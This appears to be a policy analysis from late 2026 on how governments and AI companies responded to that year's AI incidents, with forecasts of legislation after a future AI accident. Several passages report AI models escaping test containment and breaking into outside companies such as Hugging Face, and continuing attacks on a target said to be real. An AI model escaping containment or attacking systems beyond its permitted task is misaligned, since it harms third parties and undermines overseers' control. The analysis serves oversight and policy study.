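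Each company will choose its own auditor, possibly before it has written the standards to audit against. The steamboat law of 1838 similarly left its inspectors without clear standards. Unlike boiler inspectors, the auditors must also assess AI systems that are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

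In mid-October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, relying on its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). A subpoena can force a company to hand over information, but it doesn't set rules for running tests safely.

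In Congress there are three serious bills, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in who does the testing and how much the law would require:

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | What else it would do |
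|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government staff inside the companies | Set safety standards and make developers liable when their models harm outsiders |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Independent organisations | Require approval before any release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Independent organisations | Leave out binding federal safety standards |

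The SAFE draft would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, companies would not have to meet most requirements until July 2028. That would be more than 23 months after OpenAI's disclosure, about as long as American reactor operators took to put emergency plans into effect after Three Mile Island.

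None of the bills is close to a final vote, and any that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help, since Maloy is the only Republican among the main sponsors. But Trump would still have to sign any bill, or Congress would have to override his veto.

### What was already under way

Several of the proposals now under discussion are older than the incidents. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for AI in an essay on X. The post's ID number dates it to 14 July, a week before OpenAI's disclosure. He modeled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate one another under government supervision.

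In mid-September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, cited a CNN report that Hassabis's essay, rather than that month's alarm over AI safety, had started the talks. The July and August incidents may have kept the companies talking, but they don't explain where the idea came from.

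On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed another draft AI bill in Congress, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

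Obernolte and others introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. They could hardly have written it in two days, and its main provisions, such as independent audits and incident reporting, had little to do with Hugging Face. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes it as a way to avoid rules that differ from state to state. By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

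The proposals became much stronger between June and December. The June draft would have overridden state laws, while none of the December bills would override stronger state laws. After a similar fight in 1990, Congress let states keep stricter liability rules for oil spills. The incidents probably contributed to the stronger proposals, but so did a change in sponsors. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, so Trahan no longer had to write a text that both could accept. Kahn found that earlier disasters also brought bolder bills but, on average, no more support for them, so the stronger bills are not good evidence that more members want to pass one.

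The government's own voluntary scheme also came first. On 2 June, Trump signed an order on AI oversight, less than two weeks after postponing the ceremony for a similar one (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). According to Newsday, the order lets officials examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees.

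California and the European Union already had AI laws before the 2026 incidents. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, requires safety testing and incident reporting for the most powerful models (Aletihad, 2026). California passed its transparency law for advanced AI about a year before *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examined how the state was implementing it. Lawmakers passed both laws without a major AI accident, and neither counts toward how quickly governments responded to the 2026 incidents.

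| Step | Date | Full months after 21 July | Link to the incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | 14 July | Before | None |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July | 0 | None at first, plausible for the December revision |
| OpenAI's training pause | By 26 August | 1 | Direct, though Astra's abilities also mattered |
| White House accord | 29 September | 2 | Plausible |
| Super Intelligence Force | 4 October | 2 | Plausible, and direct for its first instruction |
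| FTC subpoenas | Confirmed mid-October | 2 | Direct |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | 15 October | 2 | Plausible |
| Assessors inside OpenAI | Mid-November | 3 | Plausible |
| Anthropic's training delay | 30 November | 4 | None, according to Amodei |
| Deadlines for the accord | 3 December | 4 | Plausible |

The best evidence of a direct effect is in the companies' own testing and AISI's. AISI is adding finer controls on internet access, as well as monitoring that can block a model's actions during a test, and attributes both changes to the July incident.

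### Four and a half months after earlier accidents

| Accident | State after four and a half months | Next major step |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, August 1979 | Presidential commission at work, and executives had decided to create INPO | INPO founded, month 9 |
| Chernobyl, September 1986 | Experts had drafted two treaties | Governments adopted them, month 5 |
| Fukushima, July 2011 | Old regulator still in charge | Law creating a new regulator, month 15 |
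| Piper Alpha, November 1988 | Public inquiry under way | Inquiry report, month 28 |
| Deepwater Horizon, September 2010 | Regulator breaking up, and deepwater drilling stopped for every company | Binding safety rules, month 6 |
| AI incidents, December 2026 | Task force, voluntary promises, outside assessors and three bills | Not yet known |

The response to the AI incidents so far looks most like the response to Three Mile Island as of August 1979. In both cases, industry leaders wanted a common safety body but had not founded one, and the government had made no new permanent rules. The utilities were probably further along, because they had a detailed plan for INPO by the end of October 1979, while the AI companies were still discussing a common body when CNN reported their talks in September 2026.

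The response to the AI incidents compares less well with the response to Deepwater Horizon. Four and a half months after that disaster, the Interior Department's drilling moratorium was still in force, and binding rules came a month later. When the AI incidents happened, no American regulator had issued an AI licence that it could suspend. OpenAI and Anthropic each decided to pause or delay some of their work, but their rivals didn't have to do the same.

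Britain had much less in place after Piper Alpha, only an inquiry with two years still to run. Yet that inquiry led to the most thorough reform of any accident in the comparison, partly because the government had committed itself to an independent investigation. METR's investigations are the closest thing to an inquiry in the AI response, but the companies invited them and nobody has promised to act on the findings.

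### Warning shot, containment failure or publicity?

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" for the company and the world, and sees it as evidence that capable AI agents can get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. Some safety experts said the models may have crossed into a risk category for which OpenAI's own policy required a temporary pause in development (Fortune, 2026).

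Outlook Business' *OpenAI's AI models escaped a safety test and hacked Hugging Face* calls the break-in the earliest known case in which a leading AI model broke out of a test and then compromised an outside company. Anthropic had disclosed in April that an early version of Mythos escaped from an isolated computer and reached the internet, but a researcher had challenged the model to escape, and it did not breach any outside company.

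Others suspect that the companies disclosed the incidents for publicity. Chirag Mehta, an analyst, parodied Anthropic's announcement as a boast that it was "much better than OpenAI" because it had three incidents to report, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*. An AI company may well benefit if people think its models are alarmingly powerful. But publicity doesn't explain why AISI, a government body with no model to sell, reported similar behaviour in its own tests. Subpoenas also followed the disclosures, and OpenAI reported significant costs and delays to its research.

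Another analyst, Kolsky, raised a better objection, that it was unclear whether the models were escaping on their own. Staff had told them to hack something, left safeguards off and in some cases connected them to the internet by mistake. Still, nobody had told OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face. AISI later replayed its own scenario and reported on 23 October that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. That makes it harder to explain the behaviour entirely as a model mistaking reality for a game.

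Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos took the incidents seriously but saw an ordinary security failure. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, he described OpenAI's case as "more of a containment story than an attacker story". OpenAI's own findings partly support this view. It found that its current monitoring would have caught the activity more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. When it tested models with ChatGPT's standard software and instructions, their tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100.

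If McKerchar is right, better-sealed tests and closer monitoring would deal with most of the problem, and those are the reforms that companies have adopted fastest. OpenAI agrees that containment failed, but it expects the danger to grow as models improve. If so, somebody may need the power to slow development, because companies that pause voluntarily can restart whenever they choose. Of the three bills, only the SAFE draft directly addresses the pace of development. It would let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities and require a minimum level of human oversight, which could prevent companies from fully automating AI research.

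## What forecast does the record support for an AI warning shot?

If an AI accident in the United States killed dozens of people, and officials soon agreed whose system had caused it, the industrial record supports a 25–60 per cent chance of a binding American law in response within two years, and a 40–75 per cent chance within five. A new regulator or an industry safety body is less likely. The ranges are wide because the record contains only 23 dated responses and nobody has counted the disasters that led to no response.

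### The event and the outcomes

A warning shot here means a sudden accident in the United States in which an AI system's action or error kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. Within three months, most officials must accept evidence tying the accident to one company's system. The accident must also lead the national news.

The thresholds come from California's law on advanced AI, SB 53. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, criticise them for leaving out moderate harms, such as a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users. A high threshold suits this forecast, since most of the disasters in the table would pass it. Gomez and colleagues also tested their own criteria for escalating AI incidents on ten cases. The criteria worked reliably for sudden, severe incidents in which AI's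 role was identifiable, and much less well for harm that builds up across millions of conversations. The forecast has the same limit, because it counts from the date of an incident and a slow harm has no clear date.

The forecast covers three outcomes within 12, 24 and 60 months: a new industry safety body, a new or rebuilt regulator, and a binding law or rule. Voluntary promises such as the White House accord do not count.

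### From 23 responses to a range

Of the 23 laws dated in the earlier table, seven came within 12 months of the disaster, 14 within 24 and 19 within 60. The two Chernobyl treaties, counted as one law, bound states rather than firms, but leaving them out lowers the share for each period by only one to three percentage points.

Institutions need a recount, because the table gives only the first body after each disaster and mixes different kinds. Five responses included an industry body that carries out inspections or audits:

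- the Rana Plaza accord (month 1)
- INPO, after Three Mile Island (month 9)
- the Center for Offshore Safety, after Deepwater Horizon (month 11)
- Japan's nuclear safety institute, after Fukushima (month 20)
- the World Association of Nuclear Operators, after Chernobyl (month 37)

That count is generous, since unions helped create the accord and the offshore center has little power. Six responses included a new or rebuilt regulator: after Deepwater Horizon (17 months), Fukushima (18), the Grand Canyon collision (26), the Grover factory explosion (27), Piper Alpha (33) and Grenfell (58). Counting the interim drilling bureau of 2010 would add one regulator within 12 months.

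The second step adjusts for the small number of cases. If no regulator appeared within a year in any of 23 cases, the chance next time is low but not zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so the estimate is (successes + 1) / (cases + 2). For laws passed within 24 months, that gives 15/25, or 60 per cent.

The third step corrects for the list's bias toward disasters that led to reform, which people are more likely to remember. Adding the seven known accidents that led to no law within five years lowers the estimate from 15/25 to 15/32, or by about a fifth. If there were one such accident for every response in the table, the estimate would be 15/48, a cut of about half. Each figure therefore falls by between a fifth and a half. The steamboat record would justify a much bigger cut, but most of those explosions were too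 small to meet the definition above.

| Outcome | Months | Cases out of 23 | After the small-sample rule | After the selection cut | After adjusting for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry safety body | 12 | 3 | 16% | 8–13% | 10–25% |
| | 24 | 4 | 20% | 10–16% | 10–35% |
| | 60 | 5 | 24% | 12–19% | 10–50% |
| New or rebuilt regulator | 12 | 0 | 4% | 2–3% | 0–20% |
| | 24 | 2 | 12% | 6–10% | 5–30% |
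| | 60 | 6 | 28% | 14–22% | 15–35% |
| Binding law | 12 | 7 | 32% | 16–26% | 10–35% |
| | 24 | 14 | 60% | 30–48% | 25–60% |
| | 60 | 19 | 80% | 40–64% | 40–75% |

The last column, rounded to the nearest five, is the fourth step and the one that depends most on judgement.

For laws, the top of each range rises by 10 points because Congress already has serious AI bills. All six responses with a ready proposal produced a law within 24 months, compared with eight of the other 17. The increase is deliberately much smaller than that gap of more than 50 points, because five of the six were American and hindsight probably makes their proposals look more ready than they were. The bottom of the range falls by 5 points at 12 and 24 months because President Trump prefers voluntary agreements and no federal agency has a general power to write AI safety rules, so a binding rule would probably need a new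 statute. The five-year figure has no such deduction because Trump's term ends in January 2029.

Public opinion makes the upper half of the range look more plausible for an accident in 2027. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 per cent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. Members of both parties are also forming a House caucus on AI safety. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman, wrote that he doesn't think Congress will ever act against technology companies, because they fund politicians.

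The adjustment for industry bodies is based on nuclear power. All three nuclear accidents led to an industry body that inspects operators, one within 12 months, two within 24 and all three within 60. The other 20 responses produced only two industry bodies. The AI industry resembles the nuclear one because a few leading firms share a reputation. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an October 2026 opinion piece, calls them hostages of one another and thinks they could copy the nuclear operators. But AI companies have no mutual insurer for catastrophes and no regulator that can freeze every company's licence. The top of the range therefore rises by 10, 20 and 30 points at 12, 24 and 60 months, and the bottom stays the same.

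The top of each range for regulators is half the top of the corresponding range for laws. All three serious bills would create a regulator, but Congress has often given new rules to an existing agency instead. The 12-month figure for regulators is probably too high, since a new agency also takes months to open.

### Changing the reference class

The result depends on which disasters count as comparable. This table repeats the first three steps for laws, without the AI adjustment.

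| Reference class | Cases | Law within 12 months | Within 24 months | Within 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All responses | 23 | 16–26% | 30–48% | 40–64% |
| American only | 13 | 20–32% | 37–59% | 47–75% |
| Outside the United States | 10 | 13–20% | 21–33% | 29–47% |
| Disasters since 1980 | 10 | 17–27% | 33–53% | 46–73% |

The chance of a law within two years is about 7 to 11 points higher in the American cases than in the full list. Part of that gap exists because the list omits seven known failures, six of them American. Including them gives a two-year chance of 52 per cent for the American cases and 47 per cent for all cases.

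Counting only disasters since 1980 barely changes the figures for laws in the first two years, but it raises those for institutions. Before applying the selection cut, the chance of an industry body within five years rises from 24 to 42 per cent, and the chance of a regulator from 28 to 42 per cent. Four of the five industry bodies were formed after 1980, when INPO already existed as a model. A forecaster who gives more weight to recent practice should therefore lean towards the upper half of the ranges for both kinds of institution.

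The location of the accident matters more than its date. The forecast for an accident in Britain would start from the third row, although Britain's safety institute could shorten the wait by having proposals ready. The European Union already has the AI Act, so its first response would probably be to enforce or amend it. Europe took much less time to amend the Seveso directive than to write it.

### A near miss without casualties

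Only three near misses in the record are well enough documented to count. The Republic's sinking in 1909 and the Three Mile Island accident each led to a law after 17 months, while the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 led to nothing. The Republic is an imperfect example because about six people died. Applying the small-sample rule to these three cases gives a 20 per cent chance of a law within one year of a near miss and a 60 per cent chance within two.

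Those figures are much too high, because hardly anyone writes the history of a near miss that changed nothing. Cutting them by between a half and four-fifths seems more reasonable. After the same AI adjustments as before, the chance of a law is 0–20 per cent within one year, 5–40 per cent within two and 10–40 per cent within five. The chance is perhaps 10–20 per cent for an industry body and 5–10 per cent for a new regulator. Because there are only three cases, these last two figures depend almost as much on the imaginary success that the rule adds as on history.

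The AI incidents of summer 2026 were near misses, so the estimate gives a 0–20 per cent chance of a federal law in response by July 2027 and a 5–40 per cent chance by July 2028. House members responded two days after OpenAI's disclosure by proposing a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, senators were considering a "duty of care" that would let the Commerce Secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*).

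An earlier scare produced faster but weaker measures. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* links this year's executive order on early government access to alarm about how quickly Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws. The order was voluntary, so it would not count as a law here.

A near miss also has to become public before it can have any effect. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* points out that incident rules in nuclear power, aviation and the life sciences cover near misses. Gomez and colleagues found that California's law and the EU's AI Act mostly require reports only after harm. Under California's law, even the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, has to be reported only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents this summer, but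 the next company to have one might not.

### An accident that crosses borders

Six past cases are comparable to an AI accident that harms several countries. Governments agreed a binding treaty after five of them: Chernobyl (5 months later), the Titanic (21), the Torrey Canyon oil spill (about 27), the ozone hole (28) and COVID-19 (53). No treaty followed Fukushima. One treaty therefore came within 12 months, two within 24 and five within 60. Under the small-sample rule, the chances of a treaty within those periods are 25, 38 and 75 per cent, and the selection cut lowers them to 13–20, 19–30 and 38–60 per cent.

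AI has no treaty-drafting body, and the United States and China are rivals. Halving the bottom of each range to allow for this gives a 5–20 per cent chance within one year, 10–30 per cent within two and 20–60 per cent within five.

Those figures cover any binding treaty, including one that only requires countries to warn each other. A treaty that limited AI development would be far harder to reach. Of the five treaties, only the Montreal Protocol on ozone required an industry to produce less of its main product. One success in six gives a 25 per cent chance of such a treaty within five years of a serious accident, before any correction, and about 5–20 per cent after the same two cuts.

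### How far AI would move while the law was pending

Recent measurements give a rough idea of how far AI could advance during the median time to law (17 months) and the median time to force (33 months).

METR studied progress at Anthropic with far more access than outsiders usually get. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a summary by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

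| | During the 17 months to a law | During the 33 months until firms must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent progress at the 2024–25 pace | 34 months (22–51) | 66 months (43–99) |
| Growth in the length of task AI can do, at the 2019–25 trend | 5 times | 26 times |
| Upgrades, at Anthropic's recent pace | about 7 | about 13 |
| Numbered generations, at OpenAI's pace from GPT-5 to GPT-6 | 1–2 | 2–3 |

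The second row uses the time a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks that a model completes in about half its attempts. That time doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, although the estimate for any one model could be wrong by a factor of more than two. If progress has sped up since 2025, the figures of 5 times and 26 times are too low.

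The third row counts two upgrades in about five months, based on Anthropic's releases between June and November. Mythos 5 was available by 12 June, Fable 5.1 followed, and on 9 November METR (2026) published its evaluation of Mythos 5.2, which it judged a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. The fourth row covers OpenAI's move from GPT-5 to GPT-6, which took about thirteen months, so the pace depends heavily on what counts as a generation.

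There are reasons to treat the first row with caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Better scores also may not mean equally better work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

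Even the lowest figure, 22 months of ordinary progress before a law passes, would matter for how Congress writes it. At twice the 2024–25 pace, AI would make three years' worth of progress during the 18-month delay in the SAFE AI Act draft alone. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. The bill's emergency power to halt a model has no such delay, so it is the part least likely to be out of date when officials first need it.

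### What forecasters and experts expect

Few published forecasts cover what would happen after an AI accident. The clearest comes from a 2023 workshop run by Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Participants gave a 30 per cent chance that the United States would limit the computing power used to train AI by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe came first, and 10 per cent otherwise. They counted an event as a moderate catastrophe if a senior leader of a permanent member of the UN Security Council publicly expressed concern about it. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and the United States had set no such limits by the deadline.

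The useful part of the estimate is that an accident would triple the chance of a law. In May 2025, a crowd on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* page put the chance of a substantive federal AI law before 2026 at about 4 per cent, and its forecast fell to 1 per cent by December. Tripling the May figure gives 12 per cent over eight months, near the bottom of the 10–35 per cent range for the first year. The chance of a law without an accident has probably risen since then, so the middle of the range is easier to defend now.

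More recent questions cover U.S. action on AI safety in 2026, with or without an accident. Forecasters on Metaculus put the probability at 21 per cent in July for *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, and traders on the prediction market Manifold put it at 26 per cent in May for their version of the question. Both questions would count an executive order that imposed a new safety requirement on companies, which is much easier to issue than a statute is to pass.

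Experts surveyed for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, by Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, thought comprehensive federal measures were unlikely within five to ten years. That is more pessimistic than the five-year range of 40–75 per cent, but the two are compatible because most of the laws in the table were narrow and the survey did not assume an accident.

The largest recent survey suggests that governments may act before a disaster. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts made in May and June 2026 by a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. The median expert and median superforecaster both gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

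Two days after the survey closed, the American government used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not count as restricting a release because the models were already out. But it shows that officials can act through existing powers, and a forecast of new laws would not include such orders.

AI experts who think regulation will require a disaster often mention Chernobyl. Computer scientist Stuart Russell told Noema that one AI chief executive expects governments to step in only after a "Chernobyl-scale disaster" and regards that as the best case (*AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, warned in November of an AI Chernobyl, according to Kennedy (2026), *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*.

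Chernobyl is an odd example of a disaster that brings an industry under control, since neither of the two treaties that quickly followed it bound any company. If the chief executive hopes for government-enforced limits on the race between companies, Three Mile Island or Deepwater Horizon would be a better precedent, because in both cases an official decision temporarily stopped every firm.

### What the method cannot predict

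The record contains only disasters that happened, so it cannot give the chance that a warning shot will come. Published estimates of that chance differ widely. The median expert in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a 62 per cent chance of an AI event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. A quarter of that chance falls by 2031, which implies about 16 per cent by then. In July 2025, the Manifold market *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* stood at 71 per cent for the period to the end of 2030. Its damage threshold is a hundred times lower, which may explain much of the difference.

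Multiplying the expert figure by the 25–60 per cent chance of a law within two years gives a 4–10 per cent chance that a warning shot comes by 2031 and leads to a federal law within two years. The market figure gives 18–43 per cent. Improving the historical table would narrow each range, but most of the gap between them would remain.

A warning shot could also change companies without changing the law, and the forecast's three outcomes would miss that change. Another Manifold question, *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?*, asked whether a single event would make several leading developers turn sharply towards alignment. In December 2025, traders put the chance at 18 per cent. Whether OpenAI or Anthropic turned sharply after the summer's incidents is a matter of opinion.

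Congress might also pass an AI law before any accident. A later warning shot would then lead to less new law than the forecast implies, as happened with Flixborough. Under the forecast, that would count as a failure to respond, even though people would be better protected.
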